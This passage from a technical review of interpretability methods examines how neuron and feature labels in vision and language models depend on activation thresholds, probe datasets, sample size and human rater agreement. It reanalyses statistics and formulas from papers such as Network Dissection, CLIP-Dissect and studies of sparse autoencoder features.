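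They conclude that neurons recognize different concepts at different levels of activation. Another possibility is that weak activations don't correspond to any concept in particular. To separate the two, they developed Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method that sorts a unit's nonzero activations into five clusters by size and finds a label for each. They also applied it to untrained networks, which have not learned any concepts. There, every cluster got a label made up of colors or of colors and very general concepts. La Rosa and colleagues call these default labels, and they are what the formula for accidental overlap would predict. In the trained ResNet18, default labels were common only among weak activations:

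| Cluster | Average IoU of the labels | Share of default labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

The labels with the highest IoU are the least meaningful, so a researcher who chose the threshold with the best average score would mostly describe noise. The default labels also depend more on how close the activations are to zero than on their rank. In a DenseNet layer that allows negative activations, default labels made up 95% of the labels in the middle cluster and 5% in each of the outer clusters.

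The averages also suggest that the ceiling influences which labels win. Dividing the share of the on region that lies inside the label's area by the share of the label's area where the unit is on gives an estimate of the label's size relative to the on region. The winning formulas are about the right size in every range, with areas roughly 0.8 times the on region at the top 0.5% of activations and between 1.2 and 2.7 times the on region in the five clusters.

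Still, the three strongest clusters have specific labels that random activations would not produce. One unit responds to streets at every activation level, and the contexts become more specific as the activation rises. Another gets the unrelated labels "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different clusters. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that only about 15% responded to related concepts at every level, though they warn that this judgment is subjective. The number of clusters seems to matter less. With 10 or 15 clusters instead of five, under 30% of the labels were new.

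### Cut-offs in concept induction

Dalal and colleagues used concept induction, which needs two activation thresholds. For each neuron, they gathered one set of images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and another that activated it to at most 20%. A program then searched about two million classes from a Wikipedia hierarchy for a description that fit the first set and excluded the second. The researchers chose both thresholds ad hoc.

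Earlier, they had tried four other pairs of thresholds on an incompletely trained network:

- at least 50% of the maximum against less than 50%
- at least 50% against exactly zero
- anything above zero against exactly zero
- at least 80% against less than 80%

The same 19 neurons would have had accepted labels in all four cases, and Dalal and colleagues concluded that the choice makes little difference. This is weak evidence that the labels were stable. Each "label" in this test was a list of the program's 50 best candidates, so the best candidate could have changed without much effect on the result. Most neurons also responded to either nearly all or nearly none of the test images, which suggests that a neuron's general level of activity mattered more than whether the label fitted. The choice sometimes mattered for the few neurons in between. For one, the share of matching images that activated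 it ranged from 34% to 54%.

The test on new pictures uses a third threshold, which determines when a picture counts as activating the neuron. The 2023 paper gives it as 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but its own figures rule that out. One neuron, labeled "cross walk", has a maximum of 10.90, so the threshold would be 8.72. In the final evaluation, 91% of the crosswalk pictures would have had to reach it, yet their median activation was only 4.13. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) lists identical percentages for several neurons as the share of pictures with any activation above zero, which is evidently what the earlier figures measure too. At the stated threshold, fewer than half of the crosswalk pictures would have counted, and the label would have failed.

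In the 2024 paper, Dalal and colleagues studied how often a neuron responds to pictures that do not show what its label names, a share they call the error margin. For example, 83.6% of buffet pictures activate the neuron labelled "buffet" at least slightly, and its error margin is the percentage of other pictures that also activate it. They estimated the margins from Google Images results and checked them on 1,050 photographs from the annotated dataset ADE20K, after crowd workers had added missing annotations.

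| Threshold, as a share of the neuron's maximum | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-buffet pictures that activate it, Google Images | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Non-buffet pictures that activate it, ADE20K | 40.1% | 25.8% | 9.5% | 1.8% |

False alarms become much rarer as the threshold rises, but the number of buffets the neuron misses cannot fall. The ADE20K figures also exceed the estimated margins at every threshold. For "cross walk", the figure is within the estimated margin for any activation above zero (21.5% against 28.2%) but exceeds it for activations above 20% of the maximum (16.4% against 6.8%).

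Dalal and colleagues take the margin of 12.4% to mean that, when the neuron exceeds 20% of its maximum, "buffet" is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But the margin is the chance that the neuron is on when there is no buffet. Someone reading the network needs the chance that there is no buffet when the neuron is on, which depends on how common buffets are. If 1% of pictures show a buffet and all of these exceed the threshold, then out of 10,000 pictures, 100 buffets and about 1,225 other pictures would activate the neuron, so 92% of the detections would be wrong. Even above 60% of the maximum, 45% would be wrong under the same generous assumption.

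### Measures without a threshold

A researcher can avoid choosing an activation threshold by using a measure that takes the whole range of activations into account. Three are common:

- **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen input without it. Ties count as half.
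- **Average precision** comes from lowering the threshold past one input at a time. Whenever the newly included input shows the concept, one notes what share of all the inputs included so far show it. The measure is the average of these shares.
- **Correlation** compares the activation itself with the presence of the concept, and so gives large activations more weight than small ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues call the first two metrics, as described here, "inverse AUC" and "inverse AUPRC". Their plain AUC and AUPRC still convert the activation to on or off, and vary a threshold on the concept's probability instead. A paper that reports an AUC may therefore still have chosen an activation threshold.

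A measure that avoids a threshold may still fail to tell good labels from bad ones. Oikarinen and colleagues devised two sanity checks for this, in which they took units with a suitable concept and damaged the concept's annotations. In the missing labels test, they randomly deleted half of the positive annotations, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added false positives at random until the number of positives doubled, which makes it too broad. A usable measure should give the damaged concept a lower score. To pass, a measure's score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in each test, both for real units and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly.

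Five of the 18 measures passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 (also called the Dice score) and IoU. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to see whether the right labels scored higher than the wrong ones. The last column shows how well the measures did on this test, where 1 is perfect.

| Measure | Needs an activation threshold | Real units with a drop, missing labels | Real units with a drop, extra labels | Separates right from wrong labels |
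|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | No | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| AUPRC | Yes | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| IoU | Yes | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUROC over activations | No | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| Average precision over activations | No | 99% | 96% | 0.69 |
| Rank correlation | No | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |

AUROC fails because most concepts are rare. Take a unit that is on exactly when its concept is present, in a fraction $p$ of the inputs. If half of the positive annotations disappear, the unit now has false alarms on $p/2$ of the inputs, but these are a tiny part of all the inputs without the annotation. The AUROC falls from 1 by only

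$$\frac{p/4}{1-p/2}$$

AUROC can be close to perfect for a label that covers only half of what the unit responds to. For a concept present in one input in a thousand, such a label lowers AUROC by only 0.00025, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

Average precision passed on real units but narrowly failed on simulated ones, only because of concepts present in exactly half the inputs. Cosine similarity separated right from wrong labels almost as well as correlation, but it changes if someone adds a constant to all of a unit's activations, which is a reason to prefer correlation.

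Oikarinen and colleagues say the continuous measures outperformed IoU partly because it is hard to find one threshold that suits all neurons. IoU did worse even with a threshold tuned on a sample of neurons with known functions. Researchers who label hidden layers rarely have such a sample, so they may get even worse results with a conventional threshold of 0.5%.

Correlation removes the threshold but still gives strong activations more weight. Rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank, would remove that extra weight too, but it fails both tests. For most inputs the unit is inactive and the concept is absent, and the order among these inputs largely determines the score. The choice of inputs can also reintroduce a threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, a mixture similar to the one OpenAI used for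 GPT-2 XL's neurons. In the extra labels test, the score dropped for only 60% of the units. Such a mixture makes it hard to notice that a label is too broad.

### How much the strongest activations matter

Labeling a unit by its top 0.5% of activations would be a reasonable shortcut if these accounted for most of the unit's effect on the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* by setting each channel of the image classifier ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measuring how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in a validation set. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activated the channel and calculated what share of the channel's total effect came from the highest-ranked images.

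| Images included | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Images in the top 0.2% each matter nearly eight times as much as an average image, but they are so few that together they account for very little of the total. Even the top 10% account for less than a third. These figures may somewhat exaggerate the importance of weak activations, because Oikarinen and Weng add up the sizes of all the changes, helpful or harmful, so many tiny fluctuations can amount to a sizable share. They also rank whole images by average activation, whereas Network Dissection's top 0.5% consists of single locations, which may be spread over many more images.

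A different experiment by La Rosa and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They removed the activations in one cluster at a time, which changed the network's prediction for 9.7% of images when they removed the weakest cluster and for 11.6% to 13.8% when they removed any of the others. Removing only the top 0.5% of activations changed the prediction for 12.9%. The strongest activations therefore have a large effect for their number, but a label based on them leaves out much of the unit's influence. Some of that influence may not correspond to any concept on the list, since even the cluster with mostly default labels affected the predictions.

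A unit can respond to quite different things at lower activations than at high ones. Oikarinen and Weng describe a channel that responds to snow and skiing when strongly active and to dog-like animals when less active. A label based only on the top images, such as "snow", would miss the dogs. They instead describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, with the weights chosen to predict its activation on all images. This description needs no threshold and can include both snow and dogs, though it is longer than a label.

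### When a changed label is an error

If a unit's label changes with the activation threshold, whether the label is unreliable depends on the claim it is used to support. No one has a theory that a unit means one thing at the top 0.5% of activations and another at the top 1%, so a label that changes between these thresholds is unreliable. A change between the top 0.5% and the top 20% may reflect how the unit actually behaves. For example, "the strongest activations occur on snow" can be true and repeatable even when "this unit detects snow" is misleading.

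Some label changes come from the IoU measure itself. The unit that responded to animals with a slight preference for dogs got the label "dog" at a high threshold because the area labeled "dog" was closer in size to the region where the unit was on. Low thresholds produce default color labels in a similar way. To detect such cases, a researcher can compare the winning IoU with its ceiling and with the IoU that a random region of the same size would get. An untrained network provides another baseline. La Rosa and colleagues also describe a variant of IoU that subtracts the overlap expected from random activations.

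If the new label does clearly better than chance, the next step is to compare it with the old one. If one label is "streets" and the other is "streets in a particular setting", the unit has a graded response to one kind of thing, and the broader label is incomplete rather than wrong. If the labels are unrelated, such as "snow" and "dog", a researcher can test whether the unit responds to both by repeating the labeling on new images with the same activation ranges. If moderate activations consistently yield "dog" and strong ones "snow", the unit responds to different things at different strengths, and each label should state the range it applies to. If the label for the moderate range changes every time, it is unreliable even at a fixed threshold.

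When researchers combine sources of error using generalizability theory, they can treat the threshold as a facet and count disagreement between thresholds as measurement error. This only makes sense for thresholds they would be willing to use interchangeably.

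## How the probe dataset changes the label

A researcher who repeats the labeling on new inputs may get a different label, even with the same threshold. If the new inputs are more photographs from the same archive, any difference is sampling error. Photographs from another archive also change the population, meaning which things appear in the pictures, how often, and next to what. A larger sample from one archive reduces sampling error but doesn't show how the unit behaves on another archive. Van der Ben and colleagues study both effects on automated scores, using several samples from one corpus and then four different corpora.

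### How far off a score can be

Yan and colleagues treat a label's score as an estimate. Suppose the probe dataset $D$ is a random sample of $n$ independent inputs from some population. Every concept $c$ then has a score on the dataset, $\widehat{\mathrm{sim}}(f,c;D)$, and a true score, $\mathrm{sim}(f,c)$, which it would get on the whole population. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of inputs on which the unit is on and the concept present, or the unit off and the concept absent. For accuracy, a standard result about averages called Hoeffding's inequality limits the gap between the two scores:

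$$P\big(|\widehat{\mathrm{sim}} - \mathrm{sim}| \ge r\big) \le 2e^{-2nr^2}$$

This holds for a single concept that the researcher chose in advance. A label, however, is the winner among many concepts, and luck probably helped it win. Yan and colleagues therefore look for an $r$ so large that probably no concept on the list is off by more. The chance that at least one concept is off by more than $r$ cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. With $|C|$ concepts, it is enough to hold each chance to $\delta/|C|$. Solving for $r$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

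$$\max_{c \in C} |\widehat{\mathrm{sim}} - \mathrm{sim}| \le r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The length of the list has little effect on $r$ because it appears inside a logarithm. At $\delta = 0.05$, going from Network Dissection's 1,197 concepts to 20,000 increases $r$ by only 12%. But the list has to be finite and fixed before anyone looks at the data, so the bound does not directly cover labels that a language model writes.

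The winning concept's true score is therefore at most $2r$ below that of the best concept. The winner's true score is at most $r$ below its score on the dataset, and the best concept's true score is at most $r$ above its own dataset score, which is no higher than the winner's. This bound limits the loss in score but doesn't guarantee a stable label. If "sofa" and "armchair" have nearly the same true score, the winner can change with every sample even though the bound holds each time.

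For other measures, Yan and colleagues replace $n$ with the number of inputs that contribute to the score, which can be much smaller. The table shows the resulting values of $r$ for 10,000 inputs, 1,197 concepts, $\delta = 0.05$ and a unit that is on for 5% of the inputs.

| Measure | Inputs that count | $r$ if the concept is in 10% of inputs | $r$ if the concept is in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All $n$ | 0.02 | 0.02 |
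| AUROC | $n\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the concept's frequency | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Recall | Those with the concept | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Precision | Those where the unit is on | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| IoU | Those where the unit is on or the concept is present | 0.06–0.07 | 0.10 |

(Recall here has its usual meaning, the share of the concept's inputs on which the unit is on. Oikarinen and colleagues call that quantity precision, and use "recall" for what this table calls precision.)

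A concept with a frequency of 0.1% appears in 10 of the 10,000 pictures. One unusual picture then changes recall by 0.1, and every comparison used to compute AUROC includes one of the same 10 pictures. IoU and precision are more stable because the unit is on for 500 pictures however rare the concept is.

Yan and colleagues checked this on 1,000 simulated datasets of each size. For the rare concept, AUROC and recall were estimated much less accurately than precision and IoU, as the formulas predict. Accuracy converged fastest in every case, but that doesn't justify using it. Its true value in the rare-concept simulation is 0.9508, and a concept that never occurs would score 0.95 because the unit is off for 95% of the inputs.

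The bounds allow for the worst case, and typical errors are smaller. But the bounds also assume independent inputs, and Network Dissection computes IoU over pixels. Neighboring pixels in a photograph mostly show the same object, so a million pixels from a hundred photographs carry far less information than a million independent inputs.

### Relabeling on resampled data

A researcher with only one dataset can imitate fresh samples by bootstrapping. This means drawing $n$ inputs from the dataset with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then labeling the unit again. Yan and colleagues do this 100 times and count how often each concept is chosen as the label. They then build a set of candidate labels, starting with the most frequent and adding the next most frequent until the set covers at least 95 of the 100 results. The activations only need to be computed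 once, so in one test the 100 resamples added just 30% to the running time.

They applied this to Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect. CLIP-Dissect, a method from 2023, replaces human annotations with scores from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. The three networks were ResNet-50, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt-Base, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
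|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: how often the top concept recurs | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| CLIP-Dissect: how often the top concept recurs | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| Network Dissection: concepts needed to cover 90% of results | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: concepts needed to cover 90% of results | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable on ResNet-50 because it uses the concept's location in the image. That can't be the whole explanation, since the same method is by far the least stable on ConvNeXt. A method's stability on one network is therefore a poor guide to its stability on another.

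A frequency of 79% is also less reassuring than it looks. If two concepts were exactly tied for a neuron in the population, each would be the label on half of fresh datasets. But any single dataset favors one of them by chance, and its resamples tend to favor the same one. If the difference between the two scores is roughly normally distributed, resamples return that concept 75% of the time on average. A network in which every neuron had such a tie would therefore have a higher recurrence than four of the six figures in the table.

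The count also overstates how much labels change, because it treats near-synonyms as different labels. When Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on four probe sets of between 100 and 50,000 images, one ResNet-50 neuron got the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and, twice, "signage". These could all describe the same pictures of shop fronts. Another neuron got "python" twice, "reptiles" once and "sculpture" once, and only "sculpture" is a real change of subject.

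Sample size also affects which units a researcher picks for a given concept or task. *RACE* (2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3-4B that ranked neurons by their importance for programming problems. The top 1% of feedforward neurons selected with 10 problems had an overlap (IoU) of 0.58 with those selected with all 378. The overlap rose to 0.82 with 100 problems and 0.92 with 300. The last figure overstates how stable the selection is, because those 300 problems make up most of the 378.

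### Does the candidate set contain the right label?

Yan and colleagues also give a guarantee that the candidate set contains the right concept, but the formula in their main text differs from the one in their appendix. Deriving the formula again shows what their argument supports.

Suppose the right concept $c^*$ is on the list and its true score exceeds every other by at least $\Delta$. If every score on a sample is within $\Delta/2$ of its true value, $c^*$ has the highest score. By the bound above, the probability $p$ that a sample returns a wrong concept is then at most $2|C|e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$, where $m$ is the number of inputs that count for the measure.

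Now take $K$ independent samples and a set $S$ that accounts for at least $t$ of the $K$ results. If $c^*$ is not in $S$, all of those $t$ results are wrong. So $S$ can miss $c^*$ only if at least $t$ samples go wrong, and

$$P(c^* \in S) \ge \sum_{i=0}^{t-1} \binom{K}{i} p^i (1-p)^{K-i}$$

which is the probability of fewer than $t$ errors. The sum in the main text stops at $K - k(S) - 1$, where $k(S)$ is the number of results in the set. With 100 samples and 95 results in the set, that is the probability of at most 4 errors, when the argument allows 94. The main-text version is valid but far too cautious: at $p = 0.1$ it guarantees 2% coverage, while the sum above is practically 100%. The appendix also swaps $p$ and $1-p$, so that its guarantee gets stronger as the individual labels get worse, which cannot be right.

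A more serious problem with the corrected formula is that it can overstate coverage, because it treats bootstrap samples as independent when they all come from one dataset. The formula gives 94% coverage even if each sample returns a wrong label 90% of the time. That would be correct for 100 independent samples, because the right concept would turn up about ten times, too often for the set to leave it out. But if the dataset contains few good pictures of the right concept, all 100 bootstrap samples share the defect. Under the formula, raising $K$ from 100 to 10,000 would make coverage nearly certain without adding any new pictures.

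The guarantee for one sample still holds. The label that wins on the original dataset is right with probability at least $1-p$, and any set that includes it contains the right label with at least that probability. With IoU, 1,197 concepts and a lead of 0.02, the bound on $p$ falls to 5% only with about 54,000 independent inputs on which the unit is on or the concept is present. The candidate set is still useful as a list of close rivals, but its 95% is a share of resamples, not the probability that the set contains the right label.

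### Two datasets, two labels

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how neuron labels change with the probe dataset. They ran Network Dissection on a ResNet18 that classifies 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 pictures from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. For 123 neurons, the winning label passed the acceptance cutoff of 0.04 on both datasets. About half of these neurons got very different labels from the two datasets, with the main text giving 60 (49%) and the appendix 69 (56%). Some of these classifications are a matter of judgment. In the appendix, for example, they count "car" and "bus" as very different but "sea" and "water" as similar.

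| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | Pascal label's IoU on ADE20k | ADE20k label's IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 185 | chair (0.077) | horse (0.153) | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) | 0.000 | 0.005 |
| 383 | bed (0.069) | curtain (0.079) | 0.064 | 0.010 |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) | 0.018 | 0.000 |
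| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) | 0.000 | 0.006 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that neurons with several meanings do not explain the label changes. They tested whether each neuron responds to both concepts, with each dataset happening to show more of one, by looking up the score of the neuron's other label. Only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both concepts on the same dataset, as neuron 383 did for "bed" and "curtain" on ADE20k.

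That check is weaker than it seems, partly because the two datasets use different names. Nine of the 69 neurons were labeled "bus" on Pascal, and all nine score zero for "bus" on ADE20k. But ADE20k's annotators wrote "autobus", which is the label two other neurons got on that dataset. The same probably happened with "airplane" ("plane" in ADE20k), "train" ("railroad train") and "potted plant" ("plant"). These four names account for 20 of the 69 neurons, and for them a score of zero is not evidence of how the neuron responds to the object.

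A second difficulty is that rare concepts can only reach a low IoU. If horses covered 0.01% of the pixels in ADE20k and the unit counted as on at its top 0.5% of activations, the highest possible IoU for "horse" would be 0.02, and neuron 239's 0.011 would be a strong response. Concept frequencies do differ widely between the datasets, with dogs appearing in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. A neuron that responds equally to horses and pool tables could therefore get either label, depending on the dataset, without reaching an IoU of 0.04 for both on the same dataset.

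So the experiment clearly shows that the label depends on the dataset, but not how often differences in labels come from the neuron and how often they come from the dataset's contents and vocabulary. It may also understate the problem, because the 123 neurons exclude any that passed the cutoff on one dataset and failed on the other, even though their status as interpretable had changed.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe data that resemble the network's training data, and propose a way to measure the resemblance. They kept the scene classifier's features, discarded its last layer, and trained a new last layer on the probe pictures to reproduce the original predictions. The network with the new layer matched the original on 75.7% of pictures with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on what any explanation from that dataset could account for. Pascal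 has about half as many pictures, which would lower its figure even if it resembled the training data equally well. Labels from probe data that resemble the training data describe the network's behavior on that kind of picture, so someone who runs it on other kinds needs labels from those.

### The same problem in text

Text corpora have no fixed list of concepts, so mismatched concept names cannot explain why labels from different corpora differ. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neurons of the language model BERT by reading the sentences that activated them most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each of three corpora seemed to share a single clear theme, but the theme was different in each corpus. Anyone who had used only one corpus would have labeled the neuron confidently, with no sign that the label depended on the corpus.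 Across four corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the geometry of BERT's activations and to the narrowness of common corpora. Each sentence can be represented as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A corpus fills only a small region of that space, and similar sentences lie close together. A neuron's top-activating sentences are the points farthest along its axis, at the edge of the region, so they tend to be close together and share a theme whether or not the neuron encodes it. Another corpus fills a different region, so its top-activating sentences may share a different theme. The illusion also occurs for linear combinations of neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts from those that hold only within a dataset and those that hold only locally, among similar sentences.

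Some sparse autoencoder features also change their apparent meaning with the dataset, although the method is meant to find features with a single meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature of Gemma-2-9B with the automated label "mentions of living rooms". It distinguished English sentences containing "living room" from others with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC was only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. The researchers had the phrase translated into 15 languages, and the feature responded most to English and not at all to French. Its label should have been "the English phrase 'living room'", but English text alone could not have shown that the feature depended on the language.

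Other features in the same study show how a narrow dataset can suggest the wrong label. One feature responds mainly to periods and other punctuation, but it distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82 in a dataset where AI texts were more likely to end with a period and human texts with a space. A researcher with only that dataset might have labeled the feature "AI-written text". Another feature had an automated label about the names of researchers and scientific authors, yet it picked out places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989.

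More abstract labels seem to be at greater risk. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, searched about 131,000 features of an instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model for ones that indicate whether a question is answerable. They used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, in which a question is unanswerable if the passage lacks the information. The best features were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD. The researchers then tried them on four other kinds of question:

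- questions about passages in the style of SQuAD, where a few features did as well as a classifier trained on all the activations
- yes-or-no questions, where the features did badly
- equations with a missing variable, where several features did very well in a late layer and considerably worse in an earlier one
- questions about the age of a celebrity or an unknown person, where a few features did well in the late layer and nearly all failed in the earlier one

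The earlier layer did contain good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they were different from the features that the search on SQuAD had found. Each dataset led to its own candidate, so the label "unanswerable question" was too broad for any of them. Combining several SQuAD features raised accuracy on SQuAD but did no better on the other datasets than the best single feature. Ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations also transferred erratically, so the problem is not limited to autoencoders.

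### Right in one domain, or just noise

Despite these results, a label may still be accurate for the data that produced it and usable in that domain. "Horse" may be a good description of what neuron 239 does on Pascal, and a company whose users write only in English isn't affected if a feature for living rooms doesn't activate on French text.

This defense requires someone to name the domain before testing the label. Otherwise, they could excuse any failure by narrowing the domain to exclude it. The label must also be right within the domain for the right reason. The label "AI-written text" held throughout its dataset, but a person could defeat it by adding a final period. More samples from that dataset would not reveal the problem. The test needs human texts that end with a period and AI texts that don't, so that authorship can be separated from punctuation.

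Before defending a label as domain-specific, a researcher should also rule out noise, and that takes at least two samples from each dataset. One could split the pictures of datasets A and B into random halves and label every unit four times. Let $w_A$ be the share of units that get the same label from both halves of A, $w_B$ the same for B, and $b$ the share that get the same label from a half of A and a half of B. Suppose a half of A returns the best label for its population with probability $s_A$, a half of B does so with probability $s_B$, and wrong labels rarely coincide. Then $w_A \approx s_A^2$ and $w_B \approx s_B^2$. If $h$ is the share of units with the same best label in both populations, $b \approx h\, s_A s_B$, and so

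$$h \approx \frac{b}{\sqrt{w_A w_B}}$$

Suppose the labels agree across datasets for half of the units. If two halves of the same dataset agree for 90%, then $h$ is about 0.56, and the best label for many units depends on the domain. If the halves agree for only 55%, $h$ is about 0.91 and nearly all the disagreement is noise. Ramaswamy and colleagues measured only $b$, which was 0.44 or 0.51, depending on the count used. Some individual neurons are still clear cases. On Pascal, neuron 257 scored 0.279 for "bus" and 0.005 for "tent", a gap that sampling noise is unlikely to explain.

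Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, made both comparisons for neurons that supposedly signal false answers. They had Gemma 3 4B answer questions from three datasets and trained a classifier on each, with a penalty that left it using only 4 to 10 of the model's 348,160 feedforward neurons. Overlap is again measured by IoU.

| Comparison | Overlap |
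|---|---|
| Resamples of TriviaQA (general trivia) | 0.47 |
| Resamples of BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.69 |
| Resamples of NQ-Open (web search questions) | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA with BioASQ | 0.29 |
| TriviaQA with NQ-Open | 0.08 |
| BioASQ with NQ-Open | 0.00 |

The overlap of 0.29 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is weaker evidence of domain-specific neurons than a comparison with a perfect overlap of 1 suggests. TriviaQA reaches only 0.47 with itself when resampled, so much of the difference is probably noise. The overlap of zero between BioASQ and NQ-Open is better evidence of a real difference, though the sets contain just 8 and 4 neurons and each resampling figure comes from five resamples.

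The selected neurons can really differ between the two domains even if the network handles both in the same way, because different neurons can evidently carry much of the same information. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of the 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with neurons outside the selection, so the choice among them was partly arbitrary. In a separate test, the classifier from NQ-Open detected false answers on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.81.

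Drawing a new sample from the same population can change results more than switching to a new population. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that circuits, the subsets of a network's connections that carry out a task, changed more under bootstrap resampling than when the prompts were paraphrased. Testing only the paraphrases would have underestimated how unstable the circuits were.

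If the difference between two datasets exceeds the noise, the next step is to label both with the same vocabulary. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) uses a segmentation model to mark any concept in any collection of pictures. This would remove the "bus" and "autobus" problem but introduce the segmentation model's own mistakes. The researcher can then collect equal numbers of horse and pool table pictures from each source and measure how strongly the neuron responds to each. If it responds to horses in both sources, the old labels differed because of what the datasets contained, and one label that mentions both horses and pool tables may cover both datasets. If it responds to Pascal's horses but not to ADE20k's, something else about Pascal's pictures matters, and "horse" is not yet the right label even for Pascal.

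## Agreement between human raters

Two people can disagree about a unit's label even when they use the same threshold and probe dataset. How much their agreement means depends on the task, which may be writing a label, choosing one from a list, judging whether a given label fits, or marking whether each input contains a concept.

### Writing, choosing and judging

Raters who write their own labels can mention anything they notice, but their phrases are hard to compare. One solution is to add a simpler question. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether features from a new kind of autoencoder, which computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, are more interpretable than those from the ordinary kind. Raters wrote an explanation of each feature if they could find one, then rated whether it was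 interpretable as "Yes", "Maybe" or "No". They saw the features in random order and didn't know which autoencoder each came from. Five raters covered 150 features of the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven covered 192 features of Gemma-7B.

The researchers divided the features among the raters, so the ratings don't measure how often two people would give the same verdict, and a claim that one particular feature is interpretable would rest on a single person's opinion. The design still works for comparing autoencoders, because each rater judged features from both kinds of autoencoder, taken from the same places in the model, and the analysis compared only verdicts by the same person. A lenient rater therefore favors neither kind. On a scale from 0 for "No" to 2 for "Yes", features from the new kind scored 0.13 higher on average (90% interval 0 to 0.26), and the researchers concluded only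 that they were at least comparable.

Answers chosen from a list are easy to compare, but people make more mistakes with a long list. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Three groups looked at photographs and decided whether each concept on a list was present. A fourth group used example pictures instead of a list.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts |
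|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the concepts present that people recognized | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s |
| Time per concept | 2.2 s | 1.7 s | 1.4 s |

People with longer lists spent more time on each picture but less on each concept. The longer lists may also have contained concepts that were harder to see, so the shorter time per concept may not explain the whole drop. Results varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 25 to 29 points.

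Raters also agree less when they miss concepts. If two people miss concepts independently and never report absent ones, the overlap (IoU) between their answers is 0.56 at the recognition rate for 8 concepts and 0.40 at the rate for 32. Network Dissection's list is much longer, with 1,197 concepts.

Raters can judge whether a given label fits more quickly than they can write one. However, they usually see only the inputs that activate the neuron or feature most strongly, so they can agree perfectly on a label that is far too broad.

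### Marking pictures for a concept

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, avoided this problem by not showing raters the unit's activations. A Mechanical Turk worker saw a label and 15 pictures, and selected the pictures that showed the concept. The researchers then calculated the correlation between these selections and the unit's activations. To score well, a label must be right about pictures that activate the unit weakly or not at all, so a label that is too broad scores lower.

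Having workers mark all 50,000 pictures in the dataset would cost about $600 per label, so the researchers needed a sample. A random sample is a poor choice because most concepts are rare. If one picture in a thousand shows the concept, a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing none. The correlation is an average with one term per picture,

$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bar a_i\, \bar c_i$$

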